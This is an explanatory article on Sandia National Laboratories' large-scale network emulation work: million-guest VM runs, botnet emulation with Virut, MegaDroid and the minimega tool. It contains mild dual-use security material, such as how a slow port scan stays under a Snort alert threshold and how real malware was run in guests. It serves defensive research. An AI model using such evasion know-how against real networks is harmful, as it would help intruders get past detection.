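# Large-scale network emulation research at US national laboratories

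## What network emulation is, and why Sandia took it up

Network emulation means studying a computer network by building a working copy of it in software. The copy runs the same operating systems and programs as the original, but its computers and cables exist only as programs on a smaller number of physical machines. Researchers can attack the copy, misconfigure it or shut half of it down, and record what happens, without disturbing the original. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, has built such copies since the late 2000s and calls the work Emulytics. The copies have ranged from a handful of machines to more than a million. Because researchers can rebuild the same network after an attack has wrecked it, emulation may also suit repeated trials of AI agents that break into networks on their own.

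### The parts of an emulated network

The basic component of an emulated network is the virtual machine. The computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg defined it as "an efficient, isolated duplicate of a real machine", a definition Sandia National Laboratories quoted when it announced its first million-machine run. The physical computer is the host and the virtual machine is its guest. An operating system inside a guest starts up as it would on a physical computer, with a disk, memory and a network card, although the disk may be a file on the host and the network card may be software.

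A program called the hypervisor divides the host's processor time and memory among the guests and stops them from interfering with each other. Guests take turns on the processor, so a busy one can still delay the others. Memory sets a harder limit. Mayo, Minnich and colleagues (2009) point out in *Approaches for Scalable Modeling and Emulation of Cyber Systems* that all the guests on a host must fit in memory at once, because moving them to disk and back would slow the emulation unacceptably.

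A container is a lighter substitute for a virtual machine. Each virtual machine runs its own kernel, the central program of an operating system, which controls the hardware. Containers share the host's kernel and get only a separate view of files, running programs and network connections. A host can therefore hold far more containers than virtual machines, but a container on a Linux host cannot stand in for a Windows workstation.

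The guests also need a network. Traffic on a local network travels in units called frames. A virtual local area network, or VLAN, is a set of machines whose frames carry the same number. Switches, including software switches inside the hosts, deliver a frame only to machines in its set. Two guests on different hosts can therefore communicate as if joined by a private cable, while two guests on the same host may be unable to reach each other. A network's topology is the description of which machines it contains and which of them are connected to each other.

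### One question, four kinds of model

Emulation is one of several ways to model a network, and they are easiest to compare on a single question. In *Science and Engineering of Cybersecurity by Uncertainty quantification and Rigorous Experimentation (SECURE)*, the final report of a Sandia project, Pinar, Tarman and colleagues (2021) studied how soon a port scan raises an alarm. A port is a numbered entry point on a computer where a program may be listening. In their scenario, an attacker has taken over an engineering workstation in a power company's control centre and wants to find vulnerable remote terminal units, the field devices the company uses to run its substations. The attacker uses Nmap, a common scanning tool, to send a connection request to each of 24 devices. Four accept, which marks them as vulnerable. Eight refuse, which reveals that they exist. The other twelve don't respond.

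Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, monitors the traffic and raises an alert when it counts five refusals within 60 seconds. An attacker can avoid the alert by going slowly enough to stay below that threshold, but this delays the attack.

A physical model runs real software on representative hardware, such as a router, a workstation, a computer for Snort and 24 field devices on a bench. It captures quirks of the equipment that nobody thought to describe. It is also costly, because testing 2,400 devices means buying all of them. *Emulytics™ at Sandia National Laboratories* (Urias, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2015) adds that such testbeds usually serve one purpose and cover only a small part of the system of interest.

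An emulation model runs real software on virtual hardware. Experimenters can run Nmap and Snort in virtual machines without a theory of how either program works. The main drawback is speed. Emulation runs in real time, so a 60-second window takes 60 seconds, and small timing differences make results vary from run to run. Pinar and colleagues repeated the scan 1,000 times for one comparison. In their separate study of malware traffic, they needed 400 emulation runs of nearly three minutes each, or 18 hours in total, to cover 40 combinations of settings. A mathematical model covered the same 40 combinations in under a second.

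Running real software also involves assumptions. *Emulytics at Sandia* (Gabert, 2018), a talk on building and checking emulations, lists what an experimenter sets for every device, knowingly or not: the operating system's version and settings, the hardware, the other installed programs, and what the user is doing. A network may have thousands of devices, and in many cases changing a single bit alters what the system does next.

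A simulation model represents both hardware and software abstractly. Ns-3, the simulator in the SECURE study, works through a list of events, such as the arrival of a packet or the expiry of a timer, and skips the time between them. A quiet half minute takes almost no time to simulate, so ns-3 can run faster than real time. Nmap does not run in ns-3, so the team had to write an imitation, and the results are only as accurate as that imitation. Their version also put every field device on a separate subnet, a leftover from the example code they started with. They judged that this would hardly affect the timing, but it limited the model to 255 devices.

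A mathematical model reduces the question to formulas. Suppose the attacker probes all 24 devices one at a time, in random order, and finishes within a minute. The alarm comes with the fifth refusal. If $m$ of $N$ devices refuse, the $k$-th refusal falls on average at probe number

$$\frac{k(N+1)}{m+1} = \frac{5 \times 25}{9} \approx 13.9$$

At one probe a second, that is about 13 seconds after the scan begins. By the same reasoning, the patient attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping refusals more than 15 seconds apart, because five of them then span more than a minute. The formula works for a network of any size and takes almost no computation, but it ignores lost packets and the time Nmap spends waiting for devices that don't respond.

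The SECURE team's own mathematical model is more detailed. It tracks how many devices of each kind are waiting, being probed or finished, and computes the probability of every next step. Its average count of vulnerable devices found over time stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the 1,000 emulated scans. The model therefore reproduces the emulation, but this comparison could not show whether either matches a physical substation.

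*Science & Engineering of Cyber Security by Uncertainty Quantification and Rigorous Experimentation*, the project's handbook (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), adds optimisation models, which search a simplified network for the worst attack or the best defence. None of these approaches replaces the others. A team might use formulas to explore thousands of settings, emulation to check a few of them, and a bench of real devices to check the emulation.

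### Why a nuclear weapons laboratory

Sandia's most immediate reason for emulating networks was that it could not study attacks on real ones. Urias and colleagues note that tests and training on a working network have to stay harmless, since any disruption may have severe consequences. *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) System Cyber Security Analysis* (2012), a set of Sandia slides on industrial control systems, states that testing in place is often forbidden. Fritz (2017), in *Emulytics and IoT at Sandia*, observed that the makers of Mirai, malware that took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices, used the internet to scale it up. "As a legal entity," he added, "we would have some trouble with this approach…"

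The early work was about botnets, large collections of hacked computers that act together. Mayo and colleagues reported size estimates from 200,000 to 10 million machines, with thousands joining and leaving every hour, and no single organisation could see more than a fraction of a botnet. They argued that a botnet can be understood only by running it at full size. They based part of this argument on results by Turing, Rice and Gödel, from which they concluded that nobody can decide in advance what an infinite array of simple machines will do.

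The theorems rule out a general method that works for every possible system, but they leave room for short descriptions of particular ones, so they support emulation less than they seem to. Mayo and colleagues hoped to develop mathematical models of botnets and check them by emulation. Their more practical argument is that some patterns of coordination appear only in very large networks. The 2009 report provides no test of this, because it covers booting a million guests and leaves the study of a botnet among them for later.

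Sandia also owned the computers for the million-guest run, which used Thunderbird, a cluster of 4,480 physical machines at its Albuquerque site. Few organisations interested in botnets had access to such a cluster. The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees the US weapons laboratories, provided part of the money. Fritz traces Emulytics to Sandia's supercomputing and cybersecurity groups coming together, and to an older tradition of modelling and simulation.

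The weapons programme supplied a method as well as computers. The United States stopped its nuclear test explosions in 1992, and the laboratories now judge the condition of the stockpile largely by computation. Pinar and colleagues asked whether the same approach could secure computer networks, and they cite it as the inspiration for SECURE. In 2019, Pinar, Benz and colleagues had introduced the project in *SECURE* as an attempt to follow the path of computational science and engineering. The analogy has an important limit, because networks are, as the final report concedes, "drastically different" from physical systems. In much of physics, a small error in the input produces a small error in the output, which lets a modeller interpolate between tests. Modellers can't assume this for networks, as Gabert's single changed bit illustrates.

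Pinar (2021) said in *SECURE*, a talk at the project's end, that the team had also worked with nuclear command, control and communications in mind. The talk sketched a study of how well such a network would survive faults. Someone responsible for that network can neither attack it to see what breaks nor rely on untested expert opinion.

### The name, and the mixing of real and simulated parts

The word Emulytics joins "emulation" and "analytics". It was in use by September 2009, when Mayo and colleagues mentioned Sandia's plans for an "Emulytics Roadmap". Two months later the laboratory used it in the title of a talk on emulating botnets, *Emulytics* (2009), at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. Urias and colleagues cite a slightly later presentation for the concept, *Emulytics* (2010), by Armstrong and Rinaldi, and expand the first half of the name as "emulative network computing".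 Analytics matters as much to the programme as emulation, since a large emulation is of little use without instruments to record what its machines did and software to sort through the records.

From early on the programme also combined different kinds of model in one experiment. *Performing cyber security analysis using a live, virtual, and constructive (LVC) testbed* (Van Leeuwen, Urias and colleagues, 2010) takes its vocabulary from military training, where live means real people with real equipment, virtual means people in simulators, and constructive means that the forces are simulated as well. For networks, the paper uses the three terms for real, emulated and simulated devices. In the port-scan example, a team could put one real remote terminal unit on a bench, run Nmap and Snort in guests, and simulate the other substations. The team would then use the more expensive, realistic devices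 only where the answer depends on them. However, a simulator that exchanges packets with real equipment loses the advantage of being able to run faster than real time.

Urias and colleagues describe a training exercise built this way. Sandia emulated a small internet with service providers in cities around the world, a company network in Washington, and an industrial control system behind it. It also added real devices that it had deliberately configured insecurely. Trainees at another site joined through an encrypted connection and tried to break in from virtual workstations in Tokyo. Because the exercise was short, the designers had planted vulnerable machines along the way for the attackers to use as stepping stones. Sandia recorded the trainees' actions down to mouse clicks and keystrokes.

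*Emulytics*, Sandia National Laboratories' current account of the programme, lists six uses: training, performance analysis, test beds for new designs, networks that deceive attackers, the improvement of defensive tactics, and studies of the consequences of rare or malicious events.

### Neighbours and chronology

Other organisations also built networks for experiments, some of them before Sandia. Emulab, at the University of Utah, and DETER, a testbed for security research led from the University of Southern California, gave outside researchers networks on request, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the National Cyber Range for military testing. Sandia's researchers distinguished their work partly by size. Mayo and colleagues called even the Cyber Range too small for botnets. Gabert recalls that a Defense Department research organisation later wanted more than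 100,000 virtual machines running Windows and Linux, and that no national testbed met its requirements. In response, Sandia built FIREWHEEL, a platform for designing and running emulations. The SECURE report says that the existing testbeds work well, but that nobody had worked out how to use them rigorously enough for decisions about high-consequence systems. Among the other Department of Energy laboratories, Pacific Northwest, Oak Ridge and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory have also built emulated networks.

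The table lists the main steps in Sandia's emulation work. It starts with *Using Emulation and Simulation to Understand the Large-Scale Behavior of the Internet* (2008), a report on an early platform. It also includes Megatux, a nation-scale emulation project that Minnich, Armstrong and colleagues presented in the poster *MEGATUX*. For minimega, SCEPTRE and the comparison of physical and virtual machines, the table gives the year of a talk that describes them, so their first use may have been earlier.

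| Year | Work | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Early platform | Many thousands of emulated machines and a simple trial attack |
| 2009 | Million-guest run | More than a million Linux virtual machines on Thunderbird |
| 2010 | Megatux | A project to emulate the internet of a whole nation |
| 2012 | MegaDroid | The same approach applied to Android phones |
| 2017 | minimega | An open-source tool that launches and manages virtual machines |
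| 2017 | SCEPTRE | Models of industrial control systems, joined to simulated physical processes |
| 2018 | Physical–virtual comparison | Load measurements from a real name server and an emulated one, side by side |
| 2019–2021 | SECURE | Emulation combined with uncertainty quantification and optimisation |
| 2026 | Current programme | minimega, SCEPTRE and FIREWHEEL all on offer, with open-source versions |

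## Scale, and how a million virtual machines were booted

Sandia's million-machine run began as a convenience. In 2007 some of its researchers wanted to test software for managing clusters, groups of computers that work as one, without using up time on a real cluster. They booted a small virtual one on a laptop instead. Minnich and Rudish, in *Ten Million and One Penguins* (2010), describe how the work grew from there to a million guests, and what went wrong on the way. (The penguin is the mascot of Linux.)

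### From a laptop to Jaguar

The laptop, an IBM X60, booted 100 Linux guests in 30 seconds from 8 MB images. The researchers then realised they could do the same on every machine of a supercomputer. They turned to botnets only at this point, as "a useful first demonstration" of the method.

Next they booted 5,000 guests on a cluster of 70 machines and released among them a simple worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It imitated the Morris worm, which spread through the early internet in the 1980s. Mayo and colleagues instead describe a cluster of 80 machines with about 60 guests each. Both accounts report that the worm spread, but neither includes measurements of how it spread.

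In late June 2009 the team booted a million guests on Thunderbird, 250 to each physical machine. The run used the whole cluster, according to Route Fifty's *Sandia supercomputer boots a million virtual machines* (2009), but sources disagree about how many machines that was. Sandia's announcement, *Sandia computer scientists successfully boot one million Linux kernels as virtual machines* (2009), and Mayo and colleagues give 4,480. Minnich and Rudish give both 4,600 and 4,660, and later slides by the team give 4,460 and 4,400. At 250 guests per machine, even 4,400 machines would have run 1.1 million guests.

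Sandia's announcement also gave the previous limit as 20,000 kernels running at once. That seems to conflict with the team's own paper, *Experiences booting one million virtual machines* (Minnich, Rudish and colleagues, 2010), which lists a 2008 run of 50,000 guests on 128 machines. The paper also summarizes the team's attempts on Thunderbird as one success and one failure.

Newer machines held more guests. On Hyperion, a test cluster at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the team ran 1,024 guests on each of 985 machines, or 1,008,640 in all. An earlier abstract of *Ten million and one penguins* gives 550,000 for Hyperion, so the team presumably reached a million between writing the abstract and finishing the paper.

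The largest run took place on Jaguar, a Cray supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Combining HPC and Virtual Machines to understand Internet-scale phenomena* (2011), Minnich, Rudish and colleagues report that they had 4.5 million virtual machines running on 7,816 physical machines within 18 minutes. The paper is an unfinished draft and gives few details of the run, but a second paper from the same year repeats the figure.

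| Year of run or report | Cluster | Physical machines | Guests | Guests per machine | What the guests did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Laptop | 1 | 100 | 100 | Tests of cluster software |
| 2008 | Small cluster | 70 or 80 | 5,000 | 60–70 | Spread a simple worm |
| 2008 | Talon | 128 | 50,000 | about 390 | Not reported |
| 2009 | Thunderbird | 4,400–4,660 | over 1 million | 250 | Booted and ran test commands |
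| 2010 | Hyperion | 985 | 1,008,640 | 1,024 | Booted and joined a network |
| 2011 | Jaguar | 7,816 | 4.5 million | about 580 | Booted and joined a network |
| 2011 | KANE (Windows) | 520 | 62,000 | about 120 | Ran real botnet software |
| 2012 | KANE (Android) | 520 | 300,000 | about 580 | Booted; some received simulated location data |

### What broke on Thunderbird

The network switches failed early. A switch records which of its ports leads to each network card's hardware address in a table of limited size. A million virtual cards overflowed the table, and the switch "basically went into a seizure", as Minnich and Rudish put it, as it kept adding and removing entries. Even with a switch that didn't have this limit, each machine would have needed its own list of a million addresses to reach the others.

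The team avoided both problems by making each physical machine a router for its own guests. Each machine received a block of internet addresses and a fixed list of routes to the blocks on all the other machines. The switch then had to store only the physical machines' addresses, and each machine needed about 4,600 routes instead of a million addresses.

The experiments required constant restarts, but IPMI, the management connection administrators normally use to restart stuck machines remotely, was slow and unreliable on Thunderbird. When it failed, somebody had to walk along the racks and press reset buttons, 512 of them on one occasion. InfiniBand, the cluster's fast internal network, could not handle the restarts either, and the team gave up on it.

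The existing tools also could not start a program on a million guests. XCPU, which Minnich had helped to write, was supposed to pass commands from machine to machine but did not scale. The team instead used a script that ran on each physical machine and started the programs in that machine's guests. Another tool had a limit named UNLIMITED, set to 600,000, with a comment that nobody would ever own a cluster that large.

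The researchers' monitoring program, Supermon, used a central collector to poll each machine for data. It could sample thousands of machines several times a second but did not scale to a million. In an earlier test, 50,000 guests each sent a small packet to a single collector, which wrote every packet to a shared disk. This brought down both the network and the disk server.

These failures all happened because supercomputer software of the time assumed that every machine was running, that a file listed all of them, and that one controller could talk to each. All three assumptions fail with a million guests. Even if only one boot in 100,000 fails, a million-guest network starts with about ten machines missing, and nobody knows in advance which.

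### Computing settings and sharing out control

The team's main remedy was to have each machine work out its own settings. Normally an administrator writes a file that lists every machine and its address. Minnich and Rudish estimated that this file would take several gigabytes for ten million machines. Their tool VMatic uses one short file for the whole cluster, which specifies settings such as the number of guests per host and the first network address. When each host starts up, it finds its position in the cluster and derives its remaining settings by a rule.

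For example, a rule might give host number $k$ the $k$-th block of 65,536 addresses, and number the guests in order within that block. No two hosts can then assign the same address, and they don't need to communicate to avoid conflicts. The 2011 version applied the same idea to name servers, which translate machine names into addresses. Each host uses the next host as the backup for its name server, and the last host uses the first. Hosts can do these calculations simultaneously, so a bigger cluster takes hardly any longer to configure.

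The rules work best when the hardware follows a pattern. Hyperion's machines were numbered by rack position, with gaps, so the VMatic file had to list each range separately.

For starting programs, the team wrote Xproc, which arranges the machines in a tree. One machine is the root. Of $N$ machines that report to it, the first $\sqrt{N}$ become secondary masters, and the root sends each later arrival to one of them in turn. With Hyperion's 985 machines,

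$$\sqrt{985} \approx 31,$$

so about 31 machines become secondary masters, and each of them looks after roughly 31 others. Each machine is in turn the master of its own 1,024 guests. The root can therefore start a program on a million guests by contacting about 31 machines. It keeps no record of where it sent the others. If a secondary master dies, the machines below it return to the root and get a new one.

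Guests on one host also share a single read-only copy of the program, so the network carries it once instead of 1,024 times. Gproc, the successor to Xproc, could copy a 1 GB file to all 520 machines of a later cluster at a combined 16 gigabits per second, which works out to a little over four minutes. The ordinary method, copying to each machine separately, took about ten times as long.

Monitoring used a similar tree in the opposite direction. The goal was one sample a second from each of ten million guests, which at 128 bytes a sample comes to about 1.3 gigabytes a second, far too much for one collector. Pushmon, which replaced Supermon, sends data upwards without waiting for a request, and machines along the way combine it. If every host reduced the reports of its 1,024 guests to a single 128-byte summary, the total would fall to about 1.25 megabytes a second. Summaries lose detail, however,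 so a count of infected guests does not identify them. Monitoring also uses the guests' processor time and memory, which the team still listed as an unsolved problem in 2011.

### Why Lguest beat KVM

How many guests fit on a machine depended on the hypervisor. KVM, which is part of Linux, uses special processor features to run an unmodified operating system, and relies on a separate program, QEMU, to imitate PC devices such as disks and network cards. Lguest is much smaller because it runs only Linux kernels adapted to work with it, and it does not need those processor features. The team had started with Lguest because their early machines lacked the features, but they expected KVM to do better on newer hardware.

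For each KVM guest, QEMU occupied at least 8 MB of physical memory before the guest itself used any. A complete Lguest guest, including its support program, occupied 12 MB. Minnich and colleagues' slides on the million-guest run give a larger difference, about 100 MB more per KVM guest, perhaps because they count memory that QEMU reserves as well as memory it uses. The slides also give start times for 500 guests: 180 seconds with Lguest and more than 1,200 seconds with KVM.

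Lguest had serious drawbacks, however. Its guests could use only 32-bit software, and it could not run Windows. It was also slow at reading and writing data. Building the kernel of Plan 9, a research operating system, took almost 120 seconds under Lguest, compared with just over 70 under an early version of KVM and 12 under a third hypervisor, Xen. The team rejected Xen because it needed too much supporting software. Lguest guests also sometimes failed for unknown reasons, which the team tolerated because some machines would always be missing at this scale.

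That attitude is reasonable for a botnet, whose members come and go all the time, but not for a network where a particular server has to keep running.

### What a booted guest can do

The small guests explain the large totals. At 12 MB each, 1,024 guests need

$$1{,}024 \times 12\ \text{MB} = 12\ \text{GB},$$

which an ordinary cluster machine could supply in 2010. An office desktop with 4 GB of memory is another matter, because 1,024 of those need 4 TB. All the memory that Hyperion's million guests occupied, about 12 TB, would hold fewer than 3,000 such desktops.

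The processors were overcommitted even more heavily than the memory, by a factor of 1,000 according to Minnich and Rudish. If all the guests sharing a processor were busy at once, each would get about 3.6 seconds of it per hour. In practice nearly all of them were idle. The team also changed a kernel setting so that idle guests no longer woke up many times a second to check for work, which let a host run over a thousand guests while remaining close to 100% idle itself. The figure of a million therefore applies to mostly idle machines, and delays on the host can distort the results when many guests become busy at once.

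The guests were nonetheless real Linux systems. According to Mayo and colleagues, they could run a mail server, a web server, remote login, network routing, and small scripts that imitated people clicking on bad links. But Jackson (2009) reported in *Supercomputer Boots 1M Virtual Machines* that the team had not yet added the mail and web servers or the botnet software. SC Magazine's headline, *researchers simulate a botnet of 1 million zombies* (2009), therefore overstated what the team had done.

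Booting a million virtual machines was useful in itself for developing system software. Minnich expected supercomputers with 100 million processors by 2018 and wanted to develop software for them before anyone could build them. A million guests are enough to expose a switch table that overflows or a limit of 600,000. The Thunderbird run succeeded in this respect, and its lessons about cluster software are the best-documented results of the effort.

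### Windows and Android guests

Most botnets of the time infected Windows, so the team needed Windows guests. For this work they built a cluster in California called KANE, with 520 desktop-class machines that had 12 GB of memory each, for less than $500,000. *Large-scale Botnet Analysis on a Budget* (Minnich, Sweeney and colleagues, 2011) describes how they fitted 200 Windows 7 guests on one of these machines. They called the variant MegaWin.

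Since the researchers could not rebuild Windows, they used the Embedded edition and replaced its desktop with a plainer one. All the guests on a host shared one 1 GB disk image. The researchers resumed each guest from a snapshot of an almost-booted system, then gave it its own name and network address. This cut the start-up time from about two minutes to a few seconds.

Each guest still needed 512 MB of memory, so 200 of them would have filled 100 GB. The team made them fit with a Linux feature called KSM, which finds identical blocks of memory in different guests and keeps a single copy. If a guest changes its block, Linux gives it a private copy again. New guests used up memory faster than KSM could recover it, so the team launched ten at a time and directed KSM to those ten before launching more. By 2012 they had trimmed the guests to 128 MB. In slides John Floren presented that year,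 Minnich and colleagues report fitting 45 GB of guest memory into 12 GB, and more than 65,000 Windows guests in total.

Memory merging works this well because the guests are copies of each other. The computers of two employees with different documents and open programs have much less memory in common. The figure of 200 guests per machine therefore applies to nearly identical Windows systems just after boot. Each machine could hold fewer guests when emulating a realistic office, although the team did not measure how many.

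On KANE, the researchers ran a real botnet, Virut, with 62,000 members, each in its own Windows virtual machine. The papers report only that the bots connected to their command-and-control channel, the route by which an operator sends orders, and accepted commands. The papers give no measurements of how the botnet grew, how much traffic it produced or how it reacted to losing members.

Getting malware to run in such guests was also harder than the team had hoped. Minnich and colleagues' 2010 poster had suggested that watching a botnet at scale might let researchers skip the slow work of reverse-engineering it, but a year later the team reported doing that work. Some malware will not run in a virtual machine. Spybot had a different problem. The team used Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, as a lighter alternative to Windows, but Wine rejected Spybot's file header, which had been deliberately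 damaged in a way that Windows accepted. The team had to remove Spybot's protection before it would run. They warned that malware might behave differently in a stripped-down guest, and planned to compare the two cases later.

MegaDroid applied the method to phones. The team booted 300,000 Android guests on KANE, aiming for a city-sized test network. Because a phone's behaviour depends on its location, they generated the location data of someone moving through a city and fed it into a guest's GPS input. Software in the guest could not distinguish this from real data, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia builds self-contained, Android-based network to study cyber disruptions*. A virtual phone also needs nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, and in 2012 the team had only some of these. Sandia promised a "sophisticated demonstration" soon. MegaDroid's published record consists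 of the boot, the location data and plans for experiments.

### Ten million guests, and the comparison with other testbeds

The official goal was to boot ten million virtual machines. In the talk *Ten Million and One Penguins*, which has the same title as the paper, Minnich (2010) set out a three-year plan for the team to boot ten million Linux guests in the first year, learn to monitor and control them in the second, and run attacks in the third, including one by 10,000 machines against the other 9,990,000. He hoped to use Red Storm, a Cray at Sandia, with 1,000 guests on each of 10,000 machines.

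No account of a run with ten million virtual machines has been found. The 4.5 million on Jaguar is the largest number in the team's papers and talks, and the 2012 slides do not mention ten million as an achievement. Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega* (2016), a presentation of the tool that succeeded Megatux, refers to "hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (possibly millions)". In 2017 Fritz still described booting millions of devices as something Sandia was working towards. A ten-million run could have gone unpublished, but the later talks would be odd if it had happened.

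No findings about how a million-member botnet behaves have come to light. The two papers from 2011 call such emulations feasible but leave them for future work, mainly because the team had no good way to collect and analyse the data.

In the Sandia fact sheet *Large-Scale Network Emulation* (2012), Kroeger wrote that the technology could reach 100 to 1,000 times the size of research testbeds such as Emulab or DETER. He did not give the size of either testbed, so the claim has to be checked against published experiments. Paul Barford and Mike Blodgett had designed a botnet environment for Emulab-type testbeds that could hold hundreds to thousands of bots. Compared with 3,000 bots, KANE's capacity of 600,000 Linux guests is 200 times as large, and the Jaguar run is 1,500 times as large.

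The advantage is smaller for working Windows malware. Joan Calvet and colleagues had run 3,000 copies of a bot called Waledac, one per guest, on a cluster of 98 servers. Sandia ran 62,000 Virut bots, about 21 times as many, on about five times as many machines. This is consistent with the improvement of "more than an order of magnitude" that the Sandia team claimed in its 2011 papers. Kroeger's higher range applies to lightweight Linux guests that have booted, and it compares the number KANE could hold with the number others had actually run. In the same fact sheet, he said the technology had not been thoroughly tested and estimated that it needed another year and about $1 million before it could support network security experiments.

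The 2016 presentation does not include a number of guests per host for minimega. Fritz's example from the same year is a 10,000-endpoint model of a supercomputing conference's network, which the software generated in about two minutes and booted in two more. He does not say what hardware it used. The team's highest reported densities, 230 Windows XP guests in 12 GB and 1,200 Linux guests on a single machine, date from 2011 and 2012. Judging roughly by memory, a recent host with 1 TB could hold about 250 desktops of 4 GB each without merging memory, and more if the desktops are alike.

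### How large a botnet experiment has to be

Some botnet behaviour is said to appear only in very large networks, and Minnich and Rudish put the threshold at tens of thousands of infected machines. In their 2011 papers, the team added that extrapolating from an experiment a hundred or a thousand times smaller risks missing crucial effects.

In his 2010 talk, Minnich gave a more specific reason. Many botnets had no central server, and their members found each other through Kademlia, a method from file-sharing networks. Kademlia gives each member a random 128-bit number and treats members with similar numbers as close, wherever they are in the world. Minnich argued that the network fails if the space of numbers has too few members, and he put the minimum at 50,000 without giving a calculation. Kademlia's design makes this claim doubtful. A member finds another by repeatedly asking the known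 member closest to the target, and each step roughly halves the remaining candidates, so a search takes about 10 steps among 1,000 members and about 20 among a million. The method works at both sizes, even though both populations fill only a tiny fraction of the $2^{128}$ possible numbers. A particular botnet might still need many members for some other reason, such as a poor list of initial contacts.

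The team's own prototype also points to a lower threshold. To show collective behaviour, they wrote a harmless bot, Sandbot, and arranged its copies in a square grid. When a bot's counter passed a limit, the bot messaged its four neighbours, which raised their counters and could set them off too. Most of these chain reactions were small, but a rare one spread across the whole grid. The demonstration used 8,100 guests, and according to the slides the effect requires only 1,000 to 10,000. The rule came from a well-known mathematical model of sandpiles, so the pattern was expected, and a short program could have produced it without virtual machines. The team also listed differences from real botnets, including that the guests were too close together for realistic network delays.

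The best evidence that large experiments are useful comes from the Waledac study, whose botnet had only 3,000 members. Waledac's operators had switched to a common encryption key for all bots and stopped signing their commands, and researchers had thought both were design mistakes. When Calvet and colleagues ran the botnet, they found a bottleneck in its command traffic that probably explained the switch. They wrote that they would have missed it without running thousands of bots.

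A simple calculation shows why the necessary size varies. Suppose a server can handle $R$ connections a second and each bot calls in every $T$ seconds. The server then reaches its limit at

$$N = R \times T$$

bots. With 100 connections a second and one call every 30 seconds, that happens at 3,000 bots. An experimenter who suspects the server could find the same limit with 300 bots that call every three seconds. The advantage of the full-size experiment is that it may reveal a bottleneck nobody suspected. On a heavily overcommitted host, though, the experimenter also has to make sure that the bottleneck belongs to the botnet and not to the host.

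Size can also come at the expense of realism in the network. The Thunderbird guests sat on a simple, flat network, and in 2011 the team still listed realistic internet layouts as future work. Large numbers of simple guests suit the study of traffic floods and overloaded servers, which depend heavily on the number of machines. But an intruder who moves through a company by reading files and stealing passwords depends on what is on each machine, and a 12 MB Linux guest contains almost none of it. A few dozen complete desktops and servers are more useful for studying such an intruder than a million of these guests. The Sandia papers report no effect that appeared in their larger runs and was absent at a few thousand guests, so their case for running botnets at full size is plausible but was not tested by the published experiments.

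## How an emulated network is described and launched

The programs that started a million guests suited experiments with huge numbers of nearly identical machines. Most network experiments need fewer but more varied machines, connected in a particular way, and the experimenter must be able to rebuild the same network after every run. Sandia National Laboratories' tool for this is minimega, which its developers began in 2012. In 2016 slides, Sandia explained that OpenStack, widely used open-source software for running clouds, was slow and hard to modify, and that the developers disliked big, complicated configurations. minimega started as a simple manager for KVM guests. The developers added virtual networking and remote control of guests in 2013, Android in 2014 and containers in 2015.

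### Forming a cluster

minimega is a single program file. The command `deploy launch kn[1-2]`, an example from Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega API*, the command reference for version 2.9, copies the program over SSH to two machines named kn1 and kn2 and starts it there. The copies find each other and form a mesh, in which they pass messages along from machine to machine. An experimenter can type a command on any machine in the mesh, and `mesh send all` runs it on all the others.

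The Thunderbird team had struggled with cluster software that depended on one controller and a complete list of machines. minimega needs neither, and it has no database. Each host needs the software that minimega relies on, such as QEMU. *Module 31*, a Sandia National Laboratories guide to running minimega on several hosts, strongly recommends more than one physical network.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega Quickstart*, minimega accepts the same commands at its prompt, through a port on the local machine, or over the mesh. A script can therefore do anything an experimenter can do by hand.

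### Defining and starting guests

minimega keeps a set of current settings for the next machine, which the experimenter changes with `vm config`. They include memory (2 GB unless changed), the number of virtual processors, the disk image and the networks. The command `vm launch kvm desk[0-5]` then creates six virtual machines with those settings, named desk0 to desk5. Settings carry over until the experimenter changes them, so a server launched after the desktops gets the desktops' disk if nobody sets another.

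Containers work the same way, with `vm launch container` and a folder of Linux files in place of a disk image. minimega creates both virtual machines and containers in a paused state and runs them only when the experimenter gives the `vm start` command, so a router can be started before the machines that depend on it.

On a cluster, minimega also decides which host runs each guest. It picks the least loaded host, and by default it measures load as the number of virtual processors assigned to guests divided by the number of physical processors. An idle guest therefore counts as much as a busy one with the same number of virtual processors. An experimenter who cares about timing can put a guest on a specific host, on the same host as another guest, or on a host of its own.

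### Joining guests by VLANs

Guests join a network by name. After `vm config networks OFFICE`, minimega assigns an unused VLAN number to OFFICE and gives every later guest on that network the same number. Inside each host, a software switch called Open vSwitch connects the guests. When a frame leaves for another host, the sending host adds the VLAN number and the receiving host removes it, so the number never reaches the guests.

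The physical switch between the hosts has to support these numbers. If it doesn't, minimega can wrap the frames in ordinary packets, which reduces performance by about 30%, according to Sandia's 2016 slides.

Guests on different networks need a router to communicate. minimega supplies minirouter, a small Linux guest that forwards packets, assigns addresses, answers DNS queries and applies firewall rules. The `qos` command imitates poor connections by dropping packets, delaying them or limiting bandwidth. It affects only the traffic a guest receives, and it can't combine a bandwidth limit with loss or delay on one guest. To emulate a link with both low bandwidth and high delay, the experimenter has to limit bandwidth on one guest and add delay on another.

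Sandia National Laboratories' *Training Modules* uses the command `qos add vm_left 0 loss 0.5` and explains that the interface will drop half its packets. But the command reference defines the number as a percentage, so 0.5 should drop one packet in 200. A reader who relied on the tutorial's explanation could conclude that an application copes with 50% loss when it was tested at only 0.5%.

### Controlling and recording

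An experimenter controls the guests through miniccc, a small agent program that runs inside them. minimega's `cc` command can send files to guests, run programs there and collect files and output. Filters limit a command to guests with a certain name, operating system, address or label. The agent normally communicates through a virtual serial port, so its traffic doesn't appear on the emulated network and it works even in a guest with no network. An intruder who lists the guest's running programs could still notice the agent.

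minimega sends a `cc exec` command again when the agent restarts. Without special treatment, a command to reboot a guest would therefore reboot it again and again. The variant `cc exec-once` prevents this.

The `capture` command records either every packet at one guest interface or summaries of all traffic through a host's switch. minimega can also record a guest's screen, keyboard and mouse, and later replay the keyboard and mouse input to imitate a user.

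### Copies and clean disks

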